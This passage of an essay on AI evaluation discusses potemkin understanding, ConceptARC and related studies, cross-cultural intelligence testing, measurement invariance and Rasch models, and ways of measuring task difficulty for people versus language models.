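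Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for language models if F_l, the set of ways models can misunderstand a concept, equals F_h, the set of ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough for F_h to include everything in F_l, because a test that catches every human misunderstanding would then catch the models' as well. In practice, nobody knows what F_l contains, and models change so quickly that a catalogue of their misunderstandings may soon be out of date.

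### Models that can define a concept but not use it

To measure how common potemkin understanding is, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, assuming that someone who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and eleven psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

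The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, it had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words made a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). For generation, it had to write a new example that met certain constraints, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". For editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The potemkin rate, which measures how often models failed, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

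The figure for classifying is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 means guessing. The models therefore got about 27% of the classification questions wrong. For generating and editing, the rate is the share of wrong answers, which was 40%.

The detailed results show that not all three figures were doubled, so halving them all would be wrong. Each model had to generate one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o got seven of the nine wrong, a rate of 0.78. If that rate were doubled, GPT-4o would have got three and a half wrong, which is impossible.

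Forty per cent is a high failure rate for models that knew the definitions, but some of these failures may not come from a lack of understanding. One game theory task required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). A student who understood the idea could still make a mistake filling in that table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes generating examples of psychological biases.

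The bias classification results have a different problem. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether the writer showed a given bias. The experts might split two to one on a post, in which case a model's "wrong" answer may be a reasonable reading of it. DeepSeek-R1 got about 9% of the game theory examples wrong and about 41% of the Reddit judgements.

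A more basic objection is that the study has no human baseline, because no people did the full set of tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose those examples to make that point.

People also memorise definitions. A student can recite that in a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing strategy alone, and still be unable to find one in a table of payoffs. On the formal account, that student's interpretation belongs to F_h and answers the definition question correctly without being f\*, so the definition question was not a keystone.

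Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They tried larger keystone sets, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The larger sets helped only modestly. But ten questions are a demanding test if a model has to get them all right, since a model that is right 90% of the time will answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

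None of this affects the formal argument, which concerns only what would have to be true for a human exam to be valid for a machine. But it weakens the claim that a high error rate shows a distinctively nonhuman kind of misunderstanding. To establish that claim, someone would have to give the same tasks to people who had passed the same definition test.

Another experiment in the paper avoids human graders. Each of nine models answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If a model was right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in a separate query. The researchers also told it to produce slightly wrong answers and grade those, in case it marked everything correct. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

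Mancoridis and colleagues counted a potemkin whenever the model's grade did not match the answer's intended status, since the model must have erred in either answering or grading. They call the resulting rate of 0.62 a lower bound, because the method misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. This rate is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 31% of the time.

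However, it is a lower bound on mistakes, and some of those mistakes may not come from misunderstanding a concept. A model might slip in its arithmetic or fail to insert an error as instructed. The starting point is also weak, because nobody would conclude that a person understands kinship from one correct multiple-choice answer.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

An examiner can also ask a candidate how it reached its answer. ConceptARC, a set of puzzles by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, suits this approach. It uses the same coloured grids as ARC, but each puzzle is based on one of sixteen simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the puzzles are meant to be relatively easy for people, and that each concept appears in varied puzzles to test whether a solver can generalise it.

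Beger and colleagues gave 480 of these puzzles, written as tables of digits, to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the output grid and state the rule. At its best, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people who had seen the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study.

The researchers then read the rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid, and a human participant stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and take the second smallest of their code numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

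In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell writes that when their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an incorrect or unintended rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. But the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the people's rules, which were blank or too vague. The 90% figure leaves these out. With them included, the researchers could confirm the intended rule for only about 74% of people's correct grids. If all the unclassified answers reflected unintended shortcuts, people would have done no better than o3. That is unlikely, since people who leave a box blank are probably just in a hurry, but the real gap could be smaller than 20 points.

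A model's stated rule might also have little to do with how it got its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid the model produced, and it did in more than 90% of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong. The rules are therefore useful evidence, although a model could still have found the grid some other way and described it afterwards.

The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages hardly changed, so they describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any one puzzle.

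### Five uses of one rule

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *PotARCin* takes the potemkin experiment to five models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and to ARC puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use the rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule
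- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that could have produced it

On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models got between 63% and 89% of the ordinary output grids right but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models got 17% to 64% of the grids right and passed all five tasks on 1% to 8% of the puzzles. The ranking also changed, since Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score on the public puzzles but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude and nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

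Even a solver with perfect understanding will pass all five tasks less often than it passes one if its attention occasionally lapses. Gemini passed all five on 58% of the public puzzles, compared with the 40% expected if its successes on the tasks had been independent of one another. The drop from its ordinary score of 89% is therefore partly due to the greater chance of a lapse over five tasks, and the all-five figure understates how much the models understand.

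A better comparison with the earlier potemkin rates starts from the puzzles for which a model wrote a correct program. The program plays the part of the definition, and the question is how often the model then got something else wrong. The published counts, pooled over the five models, give these error rates:

| Task, after a correct program | Public ARC puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a pair of grids | 7% | 19% |
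| Making up a pair | 16% | 40% |
| Working backwards | 10% | 30% |

The models have probably seen the public puzzles in training, so the right-hand column is the better guide to how they handle unfamiliar material. It is based on only 128 correct programs, nearly half of them written by Claude. Even so, when models wrote a correct program for a new rule, they failed to produce a fresh example of that rule two times in five.

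*PotARCin* also reports how often a model's wrong answers matched its program, as they would if the model had misread the rule and applied its misreading consistently. They matched in 21% of the errors on the public puzzles and 17% on the new ones. In the rest, the program contradicted the answer.

A person who writes down a rule correctly can also break it a minute later by mistake. *PotARCin* did not formally test people, and only checked that at least one colleague of each new puzzle's author could solve it. The models also did each task in a separate conversation, without seeing the program they had written, whereas a person would remember it. Most of the models ran at a low reasoning setting. When the researchers removed Claude's thinking budget, the share of public puzzles on which it passed all five tasks fell from 38% to 22%, so a larger budget might raise the other models' scores.

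The benefit of asking five kinds of question, rather than one kind five times, is less certain. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five versions of the same task. When the researchers left out the task of making up a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

### When an unhuman method is a defect

Gemini's rule about colour numbers looks wrong even before anyone checks the grid, because it is so unlike what a person would say. Rejecting the rule for that reason alone would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has made a similar complaint about animal research. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an inflated picture of how people think. For example, a critic may say that a model merely relies on associations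 without asking how often people do the same. Some people in the ConceptARC study also got the right grid with the wrong rule.

A method can be unlike a human's and still work well. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learnt to add numbers on a clock by treating them as rotations around a circle and combining the rotations with trigonometry. People don't add hours this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers on the dial.

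Mitchell cares about methods for a different reason. She argues that we need to know why a system gave an answer to predict how its abilities will carry over to the human world. Claude's rule for one of the ConceptARC puzzles illustrates this. The grid shows a pile of overlapping shapes, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box containing them. This works for all the demonstrations and would also have worked for the other test grids, since the shapes on top hide part of the one at the bottom. It would fail if a shape higher in the pile were full of holes.

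The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Mechanistic chauvinism is unfair to strange methods that carry over to new cases, while Mitchell worries about methods that do not. Both can accept a test on new cases in which the suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Pfungst ran such a test when he used questioners who did not know the answers. Critics should stop objecting to how a system works if it gets these cases right. If it fails, its defenders may still look for an auxiliary factor, but they can no longer defend it by calling the critics chauvinists.

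In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new cases on a large scale. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the sixteen ConceptARC concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, because a shortcut that happens to work on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

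The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had either found a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or missed the rule entirely, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The actual 23% lies between these, which suggests that on many puzzles the model had found something that worked for some of the grids.

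That could come from learning a partial rule, or from applying the right rule carelessly. Someone who knew every rule but miscopied one grid in twenty would get all ten right on only about 60% of the puzzles. The study does not include human scores for comparison. Mondorf and colleagues have some evidence for partial rules. They trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations, and it solved all ten grids on 2% of the puzzles with three demonstrations per puzzle, and on 58% with 24. With only three, it had presumably learnt rules that fitted the demonstrations and little else, though a small network may not be a good guide to a large one.

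GPT-5.4's success was similarly fragile. *PotARCin* retested the model on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks, using ten new versions of those tasks for each puzzle. The model failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles the models represent in similar ways. They recorded the network's internal activity just after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations, then measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, where 50% would be chance. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 73% when puzzles were labelled by action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% at the same layer when they were labelled by human concept, such as inside and outside. The action figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

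The model therefore sorts puzzles differently from the benchmark, but a transformation such as moving an object is a general idea that could carry over to new puzzles just as well. It is also unclear whether people would sort the puzzles by the benchmark's concepts without being told what they were. Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses these groupings when it solves a puzzle. They suggest altering the model's internal activity to see whether its answers change.

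An examiner who tests on new cases must decide which ones are fair. In one original ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide and each row has one grey cell, whose position determines what colour the whole row becomes. One set of computer-generated variants allows wider grids, divided into three regions that correspond to the three positions. That rule fits the demonstrations, but a solver who has seen only the narrow grids has little reason to guess it. *PotARCin* tested the models' programs against variants from this set, and only about 3% passed. People would probably do badly too, so failing these variants is poor evidence that a model used a shortcut.

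In ARC, then, a person still has to judge how broadly a rule should apply. Other tasks require less judgment from the examiner. If a system diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, evaluators can test it on X-rays from a new hospital and check its diagnoses against which patients actually had pneumonia. The result doesn't depend on whether a doctor would have looked at the same part of the image.

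## Comparing scores and difficulty between people and machines

A short exam can expose every human misunderstanding of a concept only because people misunderstand it in similar ways. A language model that makes different mistakes can pass the exam without understanding the concept, which is called potemkin understanding. Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed, when they gave tests designed in one society to people in another.

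### White bears

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led research in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, where the state was collectivising the farms and opening schools. He wanted to know whether people's reasoning changed with their way of life. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria recalls that he avoided standard tests because he feared villagers would be suspicious of strangers asking odd questions. His team instead held long conversations in tea houses and gradually introduced the tasks as riddles.

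In one riddle, researchers told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old man answered that he had seen a black bear and no others. When the researchers pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see", and added that he might believe an old man who had seen a white one. A young Uzbek who was listening gave the expected answer. People with a little schooling gave it immediately.

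Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers reasoned very well about things they knew but had not learned to use the syllogism, in which two statements together imply a third. One villager's replies to a riddle suggest a different reading. Luria's team told him that cotton needs a hot, dry climate and that England is cold and damp. He said that cotton would not grow there if it was cold. He drew the right conclusion but would not take a stranger's word for the weather in England.

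Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Thought*, report a similar pattern among the Kpelle people of Liberia. Traditional adults solved only 33% of a set of verbal logic problems, mostly for the wrong reasons, while high school students in a follow-up study solved 90%. Their colleague John Gay then put a logic problem inside a folk tale about two suitors. One tells a girl's father that he must take "money and sickness", the other that he must take "money or sickness", and the listener has to choose between them. American college students and the Kpelle gave the same percentage of wrong answers, but the Americans gave more right ones because about a fifth of the Kpelle replies were irrelevant. One Kpelle listener said he would rather die than accept either suitor. The Kpelle gave irrelevant replies almost only when both gifts were bad.

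Counting only correct answers would give the Kpelle a lower score in logic, but their wrong answers suggest that some listeners declined to reason within the terms of the problem. Cole and Scribner found no evidence of a separate "primitive" logic, and criticised psychologists for assuming that a low score on a test shows the lack of whatever the test is named after. *Situating the experiment in cross cultural research* (Scribner, 1976) gives another example. Anthropologists had described elaborate skills of verbal exchange among the Kpelle, yet Kpelle adults did poorly in an experiment designed to test communication.

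The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* with two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling. With minimal prompting, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villager did. When the experimenters asked them to think of the unfamiliar premises as describing a distant planet, they reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. Both groups could therefore reason from unfamiliar premises, and schooling probably teaches people, among other things, to recognise when a question calls for it.

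A language model's training text contains enormous numbers of exam questions with their answers, so the model has probably learned the conventions of exams better than most people have. A test that underrated the villagers because they would not follow those conventions could therefore overrate the model.

### Taking out the words

In 1949 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published the Culture Free Intelligence Test, which consisted of non-verbal puzzles such as mazes, series of drawings and patterns with a missing piece. He hoped to measure reasoning without the effects of language and upbringing. Later editions have the more modest name Culture Fair. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the candidate completes a grid of abstract shapes, was designed with the same aim.

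*Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* (Gonthier, 2022) reviews a large body of evidence that visual tests do not carry over well between cultures, although there were good reasons to expect them to, since shapes need no translation. Ugandan student nurses approached verbal tests much as English students did but struggled to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Waodani adults in Ecuador copied such patterns without regard to colour and often insisted that the result was the same as the original. Me'en people in Ethiopia who were given pictures on paper ignored the pictures and sniffed, crumpled and chewed the paper, but they recognised pictures on coarse cloth.

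Gonthier points out that an interpreter can translate a verbal question into the local language, but nobody translates the medium of a visual test. When Cattell took out the words, he removed the part of the test that was easiest to adapt. Chollet also kept language out of ARC, and its grids likewise suit some candidates better than others.

Scores have also risen over time within the same countries. *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* puts the average rise in intelligence test scores at about three points a decade. Genes cannot change that quickly, so something in people's surroundings must be raising the scores.

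*The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* calls a culture-free intelligence test a contradiction in terms. Alfred Binet, who devised the first successful intelligence test, collected tasks that French schools required and kept those that about half the children of a given age could do. The essay imagines a Kpelle Binet doing the same. He would leave out sowing rice, because every child can do it, and might include the names of medicinal leaves, riddles and family trees. American children would do very badly. He would also have trouble testing for cleverness. A Kpelle acquaintance of the essay's author did not count farming as a sign of it, because "everyone knows how to farm", and instead called people clever if they win arguments or get others to help them.

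The thought experiment shows that people choose test items from the activities they value, but it does not show that every such item is unfair to outsiders. A Kpelle child and an American child might find a particular riddle equally hard, and a researcher can check whether they do.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the property they check for measurement invariance. A test has it if candidates of equal ability have the same chance on each item, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), give the formal definition, which the statistician William Meredith published in 1993:

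F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

A test item is unbiased if knowing a candidate's group does not help predict their answer once we know their level of the trait the test is meant to measure. An item that fails this condition has item bias, also called differential item functioning. A gap in average scores between groups is not evidence of bias by itself, because one group may have less of the trait.

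The simplest way to see how this works is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes its central assumption, that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the candidate's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. These units are called logits. Measurement invariance here means that an item's difficulty is the same for every group.

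Suppose an exam has two items, one asking how many times a letter occurs in a long word and the other asking for a translation from Latin. For people, the letter item has a difficulty of −1 and the Latin item +1. For one language model the difficulties are reversed, perhaps because its tokeniser hides the letters and its training text contained plenty of Latin. A person and the model both have an ability of 0.

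| Candidate | Letter item | Latin item | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 73% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Model | 27% | 73% | 1.00 |

The totals are equal but come from opposite profiles. An employer who read the total as ability on the human scale would expect the model to pass about three-quarters of the letter items, when it would fail about that many.

The equality also depends on having one item of each kind. With ten letter items and two Latin items, the person would expect 7.8 marks out of 12 and the model 4.2. Swapping the numbers of items would swap the scores. Their abilities are the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the examiner's choice of questions. Sühr and colleagues find the same arbitrariness in the MMLU benchmark, which has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a plain average favours a model that knows law.

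A model can get humanlike scores on a personality test by coincidence. Researchers have given models a standard questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 and found average scores close to human ones. But human averages lie near the middle of the scale, and the questionnaire includes pairs of statements with opposite meanings. A model that answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" scores 4 on the first and, after the scorer reverses the second, 2 on that one. Its average is 3, close to an ordinary person's, even though it gave the same answer to every statement.

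Researchers have also found biased items when comparing people with models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used Rasch methods to compare nine models with a human baseline as graders of hate speech on ten questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of question and model, the model departed significantly from its general severity. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five. All nine models were more lenient than expected on the overall question of whether a text counts as hate speech.

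### Why the method needs anchors

No amount of response data can distinguish a bias that affects every item equally from a difference in ability. Suppose every item is harder for machines than for people by the same amount, c. For a model of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, the Rasch formula then contains θ − (b + c), which equals (θ − c) − b. The model therefore gives the same answers, on average, as a model of ability θ − c for which the items are no harder than for people.

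With the two items above and c = 1, a model of ability 0 would get the letter item right 50% of the time and the Latin item 12% of the time. A model of ability −1 would have the same success rates on an exam that was fair to it. The scores therefore can't show whether the whole exam is biased against machines or the model is weak.

When one group scores lower than another, psychologists use anchor items to tell how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from items that are harder for that group. Anchor items are ones they already have reason to believe are equally hard for both groups. Suppose an anchor item has a difficulty of 0 and the model gets items like it right half the time, so its ability is 0. On letter items, a person of the same ability gets 73% right and the model gets 27%, so these items are two logits harder for the model than for people.

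*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this method to benchmarks in several languages, with English as the reference. A model might do worse in another language because it is less able in that language or because translation changed particular questions. Anchors let the researchers look for changed questions without assuming that the model's ability is equal across languages. The researchers can reasonably hope that most questions mean the same thing after translation.

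There is no agreed set of anchors for comparing people and machines. Test developers who lack anchors often assume that most items are fair and look for the few that stand out. That assumption is plausible for two groups of pupils at similar schools, but much riskier for a person and a neural network, because the fairness of most items is in dispute.

Researchers can detect some bias without anchors. In the two-item exam, the Latin item is two logits harder than the letter item for people and two logits easier for the model. That difference of four logits stays the same however the examiner shifts either scale. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) defines a biased item as one that is easier or harder for some candidates compared with the remaining items. A researcher can therefore show that letter items are unfair to the model relative to Latin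 ones, but not that either kind is fair.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones. They compare a model's IQ score to the reading of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may be a number even though the arm has no pulse. Their argument is strong against inferring a human trait from the score. It is weaker against using the score only to learn whether the model can do the tasks in the test, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative about what models can do.

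### Hard for whom?

If the order of difficulty were the same for people and models, evaluators could estimate how hard an item is for a model by adjusting its difficulty for people by a constant. Several studies have compared the two orders.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how hard people found words in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which solvers form words from a few letters, with how often models missed them. It used results from 10,000 people for each puzzle. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28 to 0.30 for four sizes of one model family, 0.42 for Claude Haiku, and 0.41 for GPT-5 mini. Words that people find hard are somewhat harder for models, but human difficulty leaves most of the variation in model difficulty unexplained.

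*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how models mark schoolchildren's short answers, found that agreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict how well models agreed with the humans. Models had trouble with things that hardly bothered human markers, such as children's spelling.

In three studies, language models misjudged how hard test questions are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates for exam questions with the real difficulties and found a correlation of 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty on a large reading and writing test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*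 (2026) found the same tendency in ten models on 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil.

Asking a model to play a person does not make its answers comparable to human ones. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) gave a questionnaire on digital skills to simulated people with specified ages and levels of education. Among real people over 60 with no more than primary schooling, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every question about using a PC, but none of the simulated people did. In the simulated answers, scanning for malware was also harder than the other skills by three to four times the full range of difficulty in the human answers.

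An evaluator has to measure a task's difficulty separately for people and for models, by asking people and testing models. The difference between the two matters most when someone uses difficulty to predict how a model will perform on a task it has not tried.

### Four ways to measure difficulty

**Human time.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals on tasks made up mostly of software work and then gave the tasks to models. They fitted a curve much like Rasch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

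P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour ones.

Models in the study succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, so human completion time helps predict what is hard for machines. It predicts best for new tasks that resemble those in METR's set. Copying ten thousand records takes a person days but a program seconds, so lengthening a task in this way would reveal little about a model's ability. METR also warns that a horizon of four hours does not mean a model can work unattended for four hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes estimates above 16 hours as unreliable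 with METR's current tasks. The strongest models have reached that limit, so the scale can no longer rank them with confidence.

**The probability of the text.** McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common. They gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the likelihood of the sentence should matter little to a person who follows it letter by letter.

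In 2024 the same researchers repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still scored higher and used fewer thinking tokens on more probable material. Later models may have narrowed the gap further, and o1 is too old to show whether they have. The approach predicts that a model which handles a familiar version of a task will do worse on an unusual one, but it doesn't predict the score. An evaluator can use it to choose which variants to try.

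*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system that rates what each question requires on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects and how unusual the task is. A language model, GPT-4o, rated thousands of benchmark questions using written descriptions of each level. The researchers then used a model's results to work out the highest level it could handle on each scale.

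This method gives the most detailed predictions of the four, because an evaluator can rate a question that no model has attempted. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reports that it predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly. How impressive that is depends on the model's usual score, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right. People wrote the 18 descriptions, so the ratings will miss anything that makes a task hard only for machines unless somebody thought to include it, as they did with the unusualness scale.

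Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates difficulty from models' results. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using a formula from the same family as Rasch's, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark is hard on this scale if capable models do badly on it, regardless of how hard people find it. The index uses a model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others, but it cannot do this for a new benchmark until several models have taken it. The scale also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, as the two-item exam depended on its mix of letters and Latin.

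Theorists have also proposed measuring difficulty by the complexity of the task, which requires no human or machine results. This measure is associated with universal definitions of intelligence.

### Is ability jagged, or is the ruler?

People who work with AI systems often call the systems' abilities jagged, meaning that a model succeeds at something difficult but fails at something easy. In the two-item exam, the model looks jagged because the Latin item is the harder one for people. If the examiner ordered the items by their difficulty for the model, the person would look jagged.

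Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, show why such patterns matter. Their performance curve, ψ(h), gives a system's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Two systems can have the same average over all tasks while one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones, so the average cannot predict what either will do when the mix of tasks changes. They propose to measure generality by how tightly success is concentrated along the scale. Their formula for the spread is:

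S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, and generality is 1/S.

The generality figure is informative only between systems of similar capability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. One that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of 3.5, so by this measure the far weaker system is about 30 times more general. The figure also depends on the choice of h. Dhar and colleagues require difficulty to rise with the resources needed to solve a task, but ranking tasks by a person's hours can give a different order from ranking them by a model's tokens, and the order determines the shape of the curve.

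Jaggedness on the human scale therefore depends on both the machine and the scale. Evaluators can test whether a different scale would remove it using machine results alone. They would order tasks by how well some models perform on them, then check whether new models' successes follow that order. If they do, the models share a regular pattern of ability that human difficulty hides. The agreement among models in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* is weak evidence for this, since it concerns their judgments of difficulty rather than their own performance.

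Other evidence suggests that one machine scale would not be enough. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed the institute's benchmark data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found a strong general factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. He also found a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at working with tools but weaker at mathematics and images. If two models have the same overall score but different profiles, a single scale cannot make both look smooth. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends reporting a profile for each system instead of a rank.

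The unevenness also has practical consequences, whichever measure of difficulty produces it. Managers assign work based on what they would expect of a person, so a model that drafts a good contract and then miscounts its clauses will surprise them.

### The case for human batteries

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Cattell, who also tried to remove culture from testing, distinguished two abilities that are part of the theory: fluid intelligence, which is used on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which rests on learning. However, Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*,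 concludes from letters that Cattell adopted this idea from Donald Hebb and renamed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognitive abilities into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory, vision, hearing and speed, and weight each at 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

That zero for lasting memory is a good argument for the method. Benchmark designers tend to write tests that current models can at least attempt, so a list of abilities compiled from benchmarks might leave out one that no model has. People compiled the human list without AI in mind, and it includes lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a model's other abilities can mask such gaps. For example, a very large working memory can make up for the lack of lasting memory. An evaluator who looked only at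 finished tasks could miss the gap until a task needed more than the working memory could hold.

Measuring machines against human abilities has other advantages. Definitions of AGI tend to change as systems improve, and a test battery fixed in advance makes it harder for enthusiasts or sceptics to change the target after seeing the scores. Scores in human terms also mean something to decision-makers. Most readers have some idea of what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any know what a score of 150 on an index fitted to machines implies. If the question is whether a system can take over work that people do, it has to match human performance, and a machine scale would have to be converted back into human terms.

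Claiming that a model has the same trait as a person with the same score requires measurement invariance. Hendrycks and colleagues can make a more modest claim without it, that the model can or cannot do a specified list of things that educated adults do. Similarly, a driving examiner can record that a candidate is able to park without having a theory of her mind.

Examiners give driving tests because the result predicts how people will drive on other roads. A model's score on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll areas may not generalize as well, because each area groups tasks on which the same people tend to do well. If models' abilities cluster differently, a model's good mark on a few reasoning tasks is weaker evidence of its reasoning on others than the same mark would be for a person. The equal weighting of the areas is also arbitrary, and two systems that score 57% may have very different profiles.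 Hendrycks and colleagues publish the ten separate scores, which are more useful than the sum.

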